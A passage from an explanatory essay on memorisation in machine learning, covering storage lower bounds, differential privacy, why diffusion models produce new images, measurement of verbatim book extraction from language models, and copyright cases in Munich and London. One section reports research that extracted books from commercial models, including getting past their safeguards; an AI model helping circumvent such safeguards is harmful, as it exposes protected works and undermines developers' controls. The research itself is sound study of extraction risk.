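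For the cluster above, with one training example, r is 0.04², or 1/625. A classifier that is right 90% of the time must contain at least two bits of information about a new member, and therefore at least 1,250 bits about the training example. At most 400 of these can be about the cluster itself, so at least 850 are specific to the sample, even though the classifier's answer (member or not) is a single bit.

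With n examples of the cluster, the minimum is on the order of d/2²ⁿ bits, as long as n is small compared with log d, so each extra example reduces it to about a quarter. A simple algorithm that stores some of the features that have not varied across those examples comes within a logarithmic factor of this minimum.

Extra examples reduce the required storage much more slowly for Gaussian clusters, whose features are continuous numbers scattered around an unknown centre. No feature ever proves irrelevant, so extra examples only let the learner average out some of the noise, and the minimum storage is of the order of d/n bits. Ten examples reduce it to a tenth, whereas two examples reduce it to about a quarter in the other problem. For n up to about √d, an algorithm that keeps part of the average of the examples matches this minimum up to a logarithmic factor. For a similar problem with features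 of 0 or 1, in which every feature is slightly informative, the required storage drops to almost nothing once n exceeds roughly √d × log d.

When the data contain many clusters, the storage requirements for each cluster add up. With k equally common clusters and about k log k examples, almost no clusters have only one example, so Brown's theorem no longer implies much storage. But each Gaussian cluster still has only about log k examples, and an accurate model must store roughly d/log k bits per cluster. More data reduce memorisation in these problems, and Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu conclude that this is the only way to reduce it without losing accuracy.

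### Do real data meet the conditions?

The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for language or images. Suppose that every cluster in the eight-feature problem fixed the same three features, though at different values. The learner could work out which features matter from a few clusters with many examples, then store only those three bits of each singleton and discard the coin tosses. Real categories share a lot of such structure, which should reduce the storage required. Brown and colleagues expect that weaker versions of their result would still hold, provided that examples mix useful and irrelevant information that the learner cannot separate.

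The learner must also start without knowledge of the source, since one that knew the clusters in advance could ignore the sample. Most practical learners start with partial knowledge. For example, a developer who adapts a pretrained model to a new task already knows a lot about which features usually matter.

Brown and colleagues also match the number of subpopulations to the sample size. For any fixed source with a limited number of subpopulations, a large enough sample contains no singletons. The long tail suggests that real samples never get that large, because new data keep bringing in new rare subpopulations. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of the field, says it is unclear whether the results apply to more typical data sets. Feldman's experiments with Zhang are good evidence that memorised labels matter for real images, but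 there is no equally direct evidence that accuracy on real data requires storing irrelevant details.

### Can a learner that memorises be replaced?

In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation. They were responding to Attias and colleagues (2024), who studied a convex optimisation problem and found that, for every sufficiently accurate learner, there is a data distribution under which an adversary could identify a large share of the training examples from the finished model.

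Sefidgaran and colleagues compress the output of any such learner. They project its parameters at random onto a much smaller space, whose dimension grows only with the logarithm of n, then add noise and project the result back. On average, the gap between training and test loss stays almost the same, but an adversary can no longer identify a substantial share of the training examples more reliably than by blind guessing.

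This does not overturn the lower bounds of Brown and colleagues, partly because it uses a different definition of memorisation. A model may contain many bits about its training examples even if an adversary can't tell which examples were in the training set. The main theorem also compares gaps between training and test loss, and a small gap doesn't make a model accurate. For example, a classifier that always gives the same answer has no gap on average and stores nothing about the training examples. Another theorem by Sefidgaran and colleagues compares losses on new data, but its projection can depend on the data distribution, which a learner does not normally know.

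The problem also tolerates error unusually well because its loss is linear in the parameters. Random errors introduced by the compression therefore tend to cancel out on average, unlike a classifier's mistakes. Sefidgaran and colleagues see no contradiction with the theorem of Attias and colleagues, because the compressed model's parameters are very large and exceed the limits the theorem assumes. Their work shows that the need to memorise can depend on the restrictions placed on the model, but it does not provide a way to solve the cluster problem accurately without storing examples.

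### The cost of differential privacy

Differential privacy limits memorisation by requiring a randomised training method to produce nearly the same distribution of models whether or not any one example is in the training set. The basic definition lets the inclusion or removal of one example change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

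Suppose there are ten equally common labels, and the rest of the training set gives no clue to a singleton's label. A model trained without the singleton predicts its label correctly 10% of the time. With ε = 1, training on the singleton can raise this by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, to 27%. In Feldman's Zipf example, this limit alone puts any private learner's error at least about six percentage points above the lowest achievable.

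The limit on storing whole examples is even stricter. With ε = 1, a model can contain at most 1.44 bits of sample-specific information per training example on average. A classifier for the cluster with 10,000 features needed at least 850 bits from its only example to be right 90% of the time.

Feldman cites an experiment from 2017 in which private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Better training methods may have reduced these losses since then. Feldman also points to studies in which, as the theory predicts, private models mostly failed on unusual examples and accuracy fell further for groups with less data. In the problems Brown and colleagues study, an accurate learner must memorise unique members of small groups with all their peculiarities, and they observe that these examples are also the most likely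 to be sensitive. Collecting more examples from those groups eases the conflict between privacy and accuracy, because differential privacy restricts what a model can learn from any one person's data but allows it to learn what many people's data have in common.

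## Why do diffusion models make new images when their training objective rewards copying?

A diffusion model that minimised its training loss exactly would generate only its training images. Diffusion models in use mostly generate new images, so they must not reach that minimum. Limited network size, the length of training and a tendency to build images from local detail all seem to contribute.

To train a diffusion model, a developer adds random noise to the training images, in amounts ranging from barely visible to enough to hide the image completely. A network learns to predict the clean image from the noisy one, and its loss is the average squared error of its predictions. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and moves a small step towards the network's prediction. It repeats this at lower and lower noise levels until a clean image remains.

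### A training set of two images

Suppose the training set contains two images of four pixels each, one all black (−1 in every pixel) and one all white (+1). Noise has turned one of them into the values 0.9, −0.2, 1.1 and 0.6. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is an average of the training images xᵢ, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the noisy image y:

prediction = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

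Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If σ is 2, the white image has a weight of 0.77, and the best prediction is a light grey of 0.54 in every pixel. If σ is 0.5, the white image has a weight of almost exactly 1, so the best prediction is the white image.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes the feedback that follows. As the picture moves towards the white image, that image's weight rises and pulls the picture closer still. By the time the noise reaches zero, practically every starting point has ended at all black or all white. With any finite training set, practically every starting point likewise ends at one of the training images. *Diffusion and Flow Matching* (Bertrand and Massias, 2026) shows that flow matching, a closely related method, also generates only training examples when its objective is minimised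 exactly.

At σ = 2, even this copying model has an average squared error of about 0.45 per pixel, because the noise often hides which image was there. But no other model has a lower loss on these two images, including one based on the true distribution they came from.

### Why overfitting can be harmless for a classifier

In benign overfitting, a model fits its training data perfectly, including any errors, and still predicts well on new data. Classifiers can do this because their training loss depends only on their outputs at the training inputs. A classifier can fit a wrong label by changing its answer in a tiny region around the mislabelled photograph, where new photographs almost never fall. The labels it gives everywhere else depend on which functions the training method tends to produce.

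The denoising loss leaves no such freedom, because Gaussian noise can turn any training image into any noisy image with some probability. The loss therefore covers every possible input, and the weighted average above is the best prediction for all of them. For this reason, Marion and Wu (2026) argue in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that full memorisation and generalisation are incompatible in diffusion models. A model that copies also fails to match the source. Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* that if a source gives no individual image a positive probability, any model that gives one a positive probability differs from it.

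Large networks can still be useful. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026), wider networks trained on 2,048 portraits produced better images, as long as training stopped when the test loss was lowest.

### Two networks with no training image in common

Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested whether a diffusion model's output depends on its particular training images. They took portraits from the CelebA collection, reduced them to 80 × 80 pixels and removed near-duplicates. They drew two subsets with no image in common, trained a separate network with 7.6 million parameters on each, and generated images from both networks using the same starting noise. They did this with subsets ranging in size from one image to 100,000.

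The researchers compared the two networks' outputs with each other, and each output with the closest image in that network's training set. They measured similarity by the cosine between two images, treated as lists of pixel values. A cosine of 1 means the images are identical except perhaps for an overall scaling.

When two networks were trained on different sets of up to 100 face images, each produced near-copies of its own training images, so their outputs differed. With 1,000 images, each output resembled a training image but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled anything in either training set. At that size, denoising error was the same on training and test images.

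Some starting points led the two networks to different faces, but the same pattern of agreement appeared with photographs of bedrooms and with a smaller network of a different design. This agreement is stronger evidence than equal training and test loss, because neither network could have got the shared face from the other's training images. It shows that the outputs barely depend on which images each network was trained on, though they could still be wrong, because two networks with the same inductive biases could make the same mistakes.

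*Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) expresses the idea as the amount of information a generated image gives about which training set produced it. With two equally likely training sets, this amount is between zero and one bit. Even if it is near zero, the weights may still contain sample-specific information that the generated images don't reveal.

### Too little room to copy

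The simplest explanation is that the network cannot store the whole training set. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter in language models. At that rate, Kadkhodaie's network could store about 27 million bits, which is more than four bits per pixel for 1,000 portraits but only 0.04 for 100,000. The figure may not transfer to image models, but the change from copying to generating new faces happens at training-set sizes where a capacity limit is a plausible cause.

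Other experiments show the same dependence on size. The usual test counts a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes experiments where the share of generated images that were copies fell quickly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the training set grew and the model stayed the same size. Training loss rose significantly over the same range, as expected if the network could no longer fit each image separately. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports an early hypothesis that generalisation in these models is simply a failure to memorise.

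### Too little time to copy

Limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because networks that are able to copy their training set train for a long time before they do. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained a network with four million parameters on 32 × 32 pixel greyscale portraits from CelebA, using training sets of 128 to 32,768 images. Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of images. Copies appeared only after about 300 steps per training image, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and nine million for 30,000.

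Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of images, using the whole training set for every step, so at any given step all the networks had seen each of their images equally often. The networks with more images still began to copy later, so the delay can't be explained by a network seeing each image less often when the training set is larger.

They attribute the delay to the shape of the training objective's exact minimiser. At low noise, its prediction jumps from one training image to another as the noisy input crosses the border between them. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and a smooth approximation stays close to the ideal denoiser for the true source. The abrupt, sample-specific part takes longer to learn when there are more training images.

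Widening the network made it produce good images sooner and begin copying sooner, by the same factor in both cases. Above a certain number of training images, which depends on the network, Bonnaire and colleagues expect no copying however long training lasts. A network therefore copies its training set only if it has enough capacity and trains for long enough.

*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) found that the training time before copying began also grew in proportion to the size of the training set in several other diffusion models of images and text. On an artificial grammar, models trained on moderate amounts of data had learned only the lowest-level rules when they began to memorise, while models trained on more data learned the whole grammar before that point. Stopping training early therefore prevents copying but does not guarantee that the model has learned everything it should.

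### Mosaics of local patches

A network's architecture may explain why it learns a smooth approximation before it copies. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that convolutional networks cannot easily reach the minimum of the training objective, where they would copy training images, because each output pixel depends on only a patch of the input.

Suppose this restriction limits each pixel's prediction in the four-pixel example to that pixel's own noisy value. At σ = 0.5, the second pixel, whose value is −0.2, is more likely to have come from the black image, while the other three are more likely to have come from the white one. The finished image can then be any of the 16 black-and-white patterns, 14 of which are not in the training set.

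For real images, Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible denoiser that sees only a patch around each pixel. It compares the noisy patch with patches of the training images and averages the matching pixels. The training patches come from the same position in one version and from any position in another. The denoiser needs no training, only the training images and a patch size for each noise level. They fitted the patch sizes to the behaviour of trained networks.

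The theory's images closely matched those that purely convolutional networks generated from the same noise. On four standard image datasets, the median R² for the best-predicted network was between 0.94 and 0.96. For networks with attention, which connects distant parts of an image, the median R² on CIFAR-10 was only 0.77. The theory also explains why diffusion models sometimes draw the wrong number of limbs. Late in generation, the model fills in each patch without using distant parts of the image, so it can't keep the number of limbs consistent.

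This denoiser keeps the entire training set and uses it at every step, yet most of the images it generates are new. Generating new images is therefore not evidence that a model has stored none of its training data.

Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, worked out when such a restricted denoiser copies. It copies when the noisy patch gives more than log₂ n bits of information about the image it came from, where n is the number of training images. With 50,000 images, the limit is 15.6 bits. If a patch gives 20 bits, that is enough to single out one training image, and the denoiser copies the pixel from it, whereas ten bits leave many candidates, and the denoiser averages over them. The number of images needed to avoid copying therefore grows exponentially with the information in a patch, and a patch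 contains far less information than the whole image.

Hunt and colleagues also found that local denoisers predict the outputs of networks with attention, including transformers, quite well early in training. The median R² reached about 0.9 after 10 to 30 epochs and then slowly declined. Since transformers have no built-in restriction to patches, convolution cannot be the only source of locality. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) cites work by Lukoianov and colleagues, who trace locality to the statistics of the images. In photographs, nearby pixels are usually the best guide to a missing one, so a network could learn to rely on them even if its architecture doesn't require it.

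The architecture still matters. In a control experiment, Kadkhodaie and colleagues scrambled the pixels of 100,000 faces, using the same rearrangement for every image. An ideal denoiser would do equally well on these images because it could undo the scrambling, but the trained network did much worse than on normal faces. The researchers attribute this to networks favouring wave-like patterns that follow the contours of an image. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence for this preference in convolutional networks, but transformers did not appear to share it.

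### Agreement without the main structure

Two networks can agree before either has learned the most important structure in the data. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) proves this for a simple linear model. Each example is a list of d numbers, and the data vary equally in all directions except a hidden one, where they vary more. The model estimates the pattern of variation from n examples and uses it to turn random noise into new examples.

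Copying disappears in this model after relatively few examples. Agreement between two independently trained models then rises smoothly as n becomes comparable to d. However, the models learn nothing about the hidden direction until n/d passes a threshold. If the variance in that direction is 1.5 times the variance elsewhere, the threshold is four examples per dimension. Just below it, two models that have learned nothing about the hidden direction already turn the same noise into outputs with a cosine similarity above 0.9, because one direction out of d has almost no effect on the average similarity.

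Real images are harder to analyse because a few coarse patterns of light and dark dominate their variation, and any two models soon match on those. Maillard and Goldt therefore devised a measure that removes this effect and compares only which components of the images vary together. To test it, they randomised the images so that the components no longer varied together but each kept its strength. Linear models fitted to the randomised portraits matched each other as closely as before, while the new measure stayed close to zero.

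The new measure rose sharply with training set size in diffusion models trained on CelebA, including those of Kadkhodaie and colleagues. Their networks therefore seem to have learned some of the main structure as well as agreeing with each other, although the linear theory shows that we can't infer this learning from agreement alone.

### What the models learn instead

Marion and Wu argue that researchers have largely explained why large diffusion models don't simply copy their training images. On this account, copying takes longer to begin when the training set is larger, and training ends first. They want the field to study what a model learns before copying begins. They separate novelty, which means not copying, from fidelity, which means matching the true distribution. A model that outputs pure noise has complete novelty but no fidelity.

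Their own experiments on CIFAR-10 show that the ratio of network size to data cannot be the whole answer. Training on more images delayed copying and improved the best image quality reached before copying began. Larger networks, in a range from 3 million to 201 million parameters, also reached better quality but started copying sooner. Smaller batches and higher learning rates improved quality too.

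The experiments also showed that the usual way of judging a model can miss copying. Researchers usually measure the distance between a large group of generated images and a group of real ones. In Marion and Wu's runs, this distance was almost the same for training images as for test images, even while the model was producing copies. Both distances also fell, rose and fell again during training. Marion and Wu could not explain this pattern, and it did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet.

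Their claim that the first question is nearly closed seems right for wholesale copying but too strong for subtler forms of memorisation. In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) found that leading image models removed noise better from training images than from new ones. The gap was largest at intermediate noise levels and grew with longer training and larger models. They also cite work by Garnier-Brun and colleagues in which generated images moved closer to the training data while test loss was still improving. A model can depend on particular training images well before it reproduces any of them. Large models do reproduce some images outright.

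### Does the same hold for next-token prediction?

An autoregressive model's loss also rewards copying. At the lowest possible training loss, a model that wrote without a prompt would reproduce its training documents, like the model that memorised the thousand random strings. But while every noisy input leads to a training image at the exact minimum of the denoising loss, next-token loss is computed only on beginnings that occur in the training text. A language model could therefore fit that text as closely as possible and still continue an unfamiliar prompt sensibly, much as a classifier can fit wrong labels and still do well on new examples. Such benign overfitting is possible in principle, but in practice too many passes through the same text eventually make language models worse on new text.

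The two losses also have different floors. Next-token loss is a code length, so a value below the entropy of the source implies a minimum number of stored bits. The denoising loss is a squared error, and its floor depends on the noise levels and on how easily the training images can be told apart, so we cannot tell from the 0.45 in the four-pixel example how much the model has stored. Kadkhodaie and colleagues give a partial conversion: the excess denoising error, weighted and summed over all noise levels, sets an upper limit on the divergence between the source and the model.

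Both diffusion models and language models have limited capacity, and the small transformers that Wang and colleagues trained on an artificial grammar also generalised before they memorised. Text has no exact counterpart to local patches, because a good language model has to use distant context. But the threshold of log₂ n bits also appears in text, where a model that had memorised a thousand random strings needed about ten bits of context to recognise one of them.

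Maillard and Goldt suggest that the most important question their work leaves open may be how to extend it to autoregressive models. Repeating the experiment with two models trained on separate datasets would take some care, because a single different token can make their generated texts diverge. Comparing the models' next-token probabilities on the same new text would avoid this problem.

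## What do trained models reproduce, and does that make them copies of their data?

Language models can reproduce some of their training texts almost word for word, including a few entire novels, but researchers have not managed to extract most training texts. Both results are consistent with models having a limited capacity that can be divided very unevenly among their training texts. Courts have begun to decide whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it, and their first rulings conflict.

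### Four tests that disagree

The most common test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data. The passage counts as memorised if the model, choosing the most likely token at each step, outputs exactly the remaining 50. A looser test accepts any prompt that makes the model output the text, though some versions require the prompt to be shorter than the text. Other researchers check whether the model assigns the text an unusually high probability, rather than whether it outputs the text. Feldman's definition of label memorisation suggests another test, which compares models trained with and without the text.

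Three hypothetical strings show how these tests can give different results. The first is a count from one to a hundred in words, which appears in one training document. The second is the opening line of a famous novel, which appears in 1,000 documents. The third is a random ten-digit number, which appears on a single web page. The model gives this number a probability of 1 in 100 million, but gives some other numbers higher probabilities.

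| String | Model continues its beginning | Some short prompt produces it | Likelier than similar new text | Removing one copy matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| counting to a hundred | yes | yes | no | no |
| the famous opening line | yes | yes | yes | hardly |
| the ten-digit number | no | probably not | yes | yes |

The model can count to a hundred whether or not it has stored that document. It has stored the novel's opening line, but removing one copy from the training data leaves 999 others. The model gives the number 100 times the probability that a blind guess would, so it has stored about 6.6 of the number's 33 bits, which is too few to produce it.

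Real quotations cause the same confusion. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found short prompts that made Llama 2 13B output a well-known line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". They could also make it output a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. Finding such a prompt therefore doesn't show that the model memorised Gretzky's line, although it may well have done so.

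They address this by running the same test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. Suppose a researcher has 999 new passages and accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. A training passage then counts as memorised only if its probability under the model is higher than that of the tenth most probable new passage. Anything that makes text easy to produce without memorisation, such as a prompt that already contains it, also raises the probabilities of the new passages, and therefore the threshold.

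Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues applied this comparison to OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in that data and 5,000 from entries dated after its cutoff. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the new ones. Predictable text therefore accounted for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one new passage behind the second figure turned out to match text in the training data.

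A 2026 dispute centred on how long a match must be to count as memorisation. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and colleagues reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after further training. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that their measure counts any run of five words found anywhere in the book, whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Liu and colleagues also generated about 100 times as much text as the book contains, using detailed plot summaries that could reveal some of its wording. Cooper accepts that their longest matches, of hundreds of words, are genuine. They did not report the same test on books the models had never seen, so it is unknown how far the main figure overstates memorisation.

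Other researchers argue the opposite, that extraction is poor evidence of memorisation because models can also complete text that was not in their training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that such studies overlook near-copies in the training data. The comparison with new text answers the general objection, because it measures how often a model produces text it hasn't stored. The comparison can't show that a text is absent from a model, because a different prompt might still extract it.

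### Whole books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated e-books used in training several language models. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time. At every position they calculated the probability that the model would continue the first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50, and they counted the passage as extracted if this was at least 0.1%.

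That threshold is stricter than it looks. A probability of 0.1% for 50 tokens corresponds to a code length of about ten bits, or 0.2 bits per token. If new text takes three bits per token, 50 tokens take 150 bits, so a passage that just meets the threshold takes about 140 fewer bits than new text of the same length.

By this measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated nearly the whole book. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports a 99.2% match with the original, and most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American spelling.

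They tried the same procedure on *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey that was also in the training data. The model wrote a different story after the opening sentences, but it named the main character, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned, so it had learned something about the book without storing its text.

A later experiment on Llama 3.1 70B separated what the model has stored from what a user could obtain. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired each of four training books with a newer book by the same author. They removed quotations of older works from the newer books, then found the most predictable 50-token passage in each. These passages had probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, or code lengths of about 70 to 90 bits. They counted a passage from the older book as memorised if it was more probable than the most predictable passage in the newer one. By this measure, the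 model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*.

Each threshold depends on a single newer book, so passages only just above it are weak evidence. When the thresholds were raised 100,000-fold, 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4% of the first three books still remained above them. But a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce, which at a thousand attempts per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per passage, a user could extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% with small differences.

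Commercial models have safeguards against reproducing protected text, and their users can't see the probabilities. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 books from four such models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact stretches of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, their best runs recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude also produced nearly all of three other books, two of them out of copyright.

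These are the highest figures, and most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. The settings also differed between models, so the results do not rank the four by how much they had memorised. GPT-4.1, for instance, refused to continue after the first chapter, which shows the effect of a safeguard but is little evidence of what its weights contain. Gemini and Grok complied with plain requests, whereas the researchers had to get past safeguards in the other two. The figures may not apply to the newer models the companies have since released.

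Older estimates were averages over large samples of training text. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* cites an attack on the 2023 version of ChatGPT which showed that at least 0.852% of its training data could be extracted. Other estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, depending on the model and the method. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million images with the image generator Stable Diffusion, using the captions of its 350,000 most duplicated training images, and extracted about 100 near-copies of training images.

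All of these experiments measure what someone can extract from a model by trying. Lemley and Cooper note that researchers know little about how often models reproduce training text for users who are not trying to extract it. Cooper co-wrote most of the recent measurement studies and two leading legal analyses of them, so it would be useful for other groups to repeat the work.

### Why some texts and not others

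The best-established cause of memorisation is the number of copies in the training data. Storing a passage saves bits each time it occurs, just as storing a regularity saves bits in every passage that shares it. Storing a 150-bit passage saves 150,000 bits if it occurs 1,000 times but only 150 if it occurs once, and takes the same space either way. Lemley and Cooper observe that models that have memorised nothing else of a book often reproduce its copyright notice, because the same wording appears in many books.

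Larger models generally memorise more, as expected from their greater capacity. But Llama 3.1 70B memorised more of *Harry Potter* and *1984* than Llama 1 65B and Llama 2 70B, which are about the same size, so size can't be the only cause. The three models had different training data and training runs, and outsiders do not know how many copies or quotations of each book the data contained.

Rarity can make a model more or less likely to memorise a text. Unusual wording is hard to predict, so a model gains more by storing it, but a text that appears only once gives the model few chances to learn it. Accurate prediction can require a model to store rare examples, yet many of the texts that researchers can extract are famous ones, which have distinctive wording but appear often.

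Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Katherine Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated text emitted memorised passages about a tenth as often, with no loss of accuracy. Extra copies contain no new information about the source, so the model loses little by not seeing them. The method works less well for a famous book, because removing duplicate files may leave quotations from it in reviews, essays and fan sites.

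Developers can also change the training loss. The goldfish loss, which Hans and colleagues proposed in 2024, leaves the same tokens out of the calculation in every copy of a passage, so the model never learns to predict those tokens from that passage. If the loss skips one token in four, the model has to guess about 12 tokens in a 50-token passage. With an even chance of guessing each one correctly, it would reproduce the whole passage less than once in 4,000 attempts. In experiments with Llama 2 models, the method greatly reduced exact reproduction and had little effect on benchmark scores. But the model still trains on the other three quarters of the tokens, so it could store most of a passage and reproduce it with different words in the gaps.

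### Tens of thousands of novels

A model whose average capacity is tiny compared with its training data can still have plenty of room for whole books. The 8-billion-parameter model has an estimated capacity of 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Its 15 trillion training tokens take up about 32 terabytes at 17 bits each, almost 9,000 times as much.

Someone who knows English well needs roughly one bit per character to specify new text, so a novel of half a million characters takes about 500,000 bits. The model could hold 57,600 such novels if it stored nothing else. One novel would take up only 0.0002% of the capacity of a model with 70 billion parameters. Limited capacity is therefore compatible with a model storing *Harry Potter* word for word and forgetting *Sandman Slim*.

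Lemley and Cooper warn that readers can easily mistake the underlying figure of 3.6 bits per parameter for a general fact about language models. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure, since a tenth of that capacity would still hold more than 5,000 novels.

Image models have even less room for the average example. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said in 2022 that his company had reduced 2 billion images to a file of two to four gigabytes. That is 8 to 16 bits per image, and it takes 31 bits just to identify one of the 2 billion images. Stable Diffusion therefore can't contain most of its training images in any recognisable form, but it can contain some of them.

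### When is a model a copy?

This question matters in copyright law because a developer whose model contains a copy of a protected work may have infringed copyright even if no user ever sees the text. Everyone who downloads the weights of such a model makes another copy, which increases the risk for developers who release open models. A court could in principle order the model's destruction. Lemley and Cooper count more than 100 pending lawsuits over generative AI, but by mid-2026 no American court had decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorised.

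In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen mocked the idea that trained models are copies of their data. He wrote that with enough squinting and measuring, one could read a *New York Times* article off a toothpick, so one might as well sue the toothpick company. On this view, the user creates the copy by choosing the prompt.

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, reply that reproduction is a symptom of memorisation during training. They say a model has memorised a work if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of the work from the model, by any means. They call it extraction when a user intentionally obtains such a copy from the model, and regurgitation when the model produces one regardless of the user's intent. In their view, a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it under American copyright law, but they take no position on whether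 that copy is lawful.

Counting bits supports their answer to the toothpick argument. The instructions for reading an article off a toothpick would have to contain the article's information, because the toothpick doesn't. The prompt that produced *Harry Potter* was only a few words long, so almost all of the book's information came from the weights.

Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, treat training as a compression algorithm, the weights as the compressed file and the prompt as a key for decoding it. On this view, the weights would be a reproduction of the training set or, more likely, a derivative work (a new work based on existing ones). As evidence, they use Noam Chomsky's grammatical but meaningless sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", Llama 3 70B gave "green" a probability of 0.2, compared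 with 0.003 for other colours, and gave each later word more than 0.9.

The example shows that the model has stored one of the most quoted sentences in linguistics, but not that the weights contain every text in the training set. Franceschelli and colleagues also rely on the information bottleneck, but that concerns what a layer keeps of its current input, not what the weights keep of the training data. They do acknowledge that a model loses more of some texts than others, and for most texts the loss is almost total.

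Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a narrower, functional approach, in which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. American law requires a copy to be "fixed" in a material object, in a form stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce the work. Under this approach, Llama 3.1 70B would not contain a copy of *Sandman Slim*, but it would contain one of *Harry Potter*, because the same short prompt produces the book every time.

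The hard cases lie in between, such as a model that produces a protected passage once in 1,000 attempts. Lemley and Cooper argue that because nobody would say the other 999 outputs were already stored in the model, it is hard to say that the infringing one was. They compare such a model to a set of ingredients rather than a finished product. Microsoft Word can likewise produce any novel, but only if the user types it.

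The comparison with Word is weak for these cases. Picking one output out of 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, and the passage might contain 150, so the model has supplied about 140. Word would have supplied almost none. If the probability of producing the passage is 10⁻²¹, picking it out takes 70 bits, nearly half the total. Counting bits gives no natural point at which a copy begins, so a court that wants a clear line has to base it on something else, such as how much effort extraction takes.

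A line based on how much effort extraction takes also moves as methods improve. Even a passage with a probability of only 0.1% may be the most likely continuation, in which case a systematic search for likely sequences can find it, or a near-exact version, on every attempt. Lemley and Cooper admit that their result is unsatisfying as policy. They add that if nobody can practically extract a copy, a court might excuse it as trivial or accept it as fair use, an American defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Lemley has represented AI developers in some of the cases they discuss, but had no clients when they published.

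### Munich and London

In November 2025, an English and a German court reached opposite conclusions, a week apart, on whether a model contains copies of works it was trained on. In the English case, which was decided first, the picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, claiming among other things that the Stable Diffusion model was itself an infringing copy of its photographs. The High Court in London rejected this claim. It found that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images, and held that a model that has never stored or reproduced a work is not an infringing copy of it.

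GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over well-known German song lyrics that ChatGPT produced in response to simple prompts. The Munich regional court held that both the outputs and the lyrics memorised in the model were infringing copies. It reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and that it was irrelevant that the model held them only as probabilities. The judgment was still under appeal in mid-2026.

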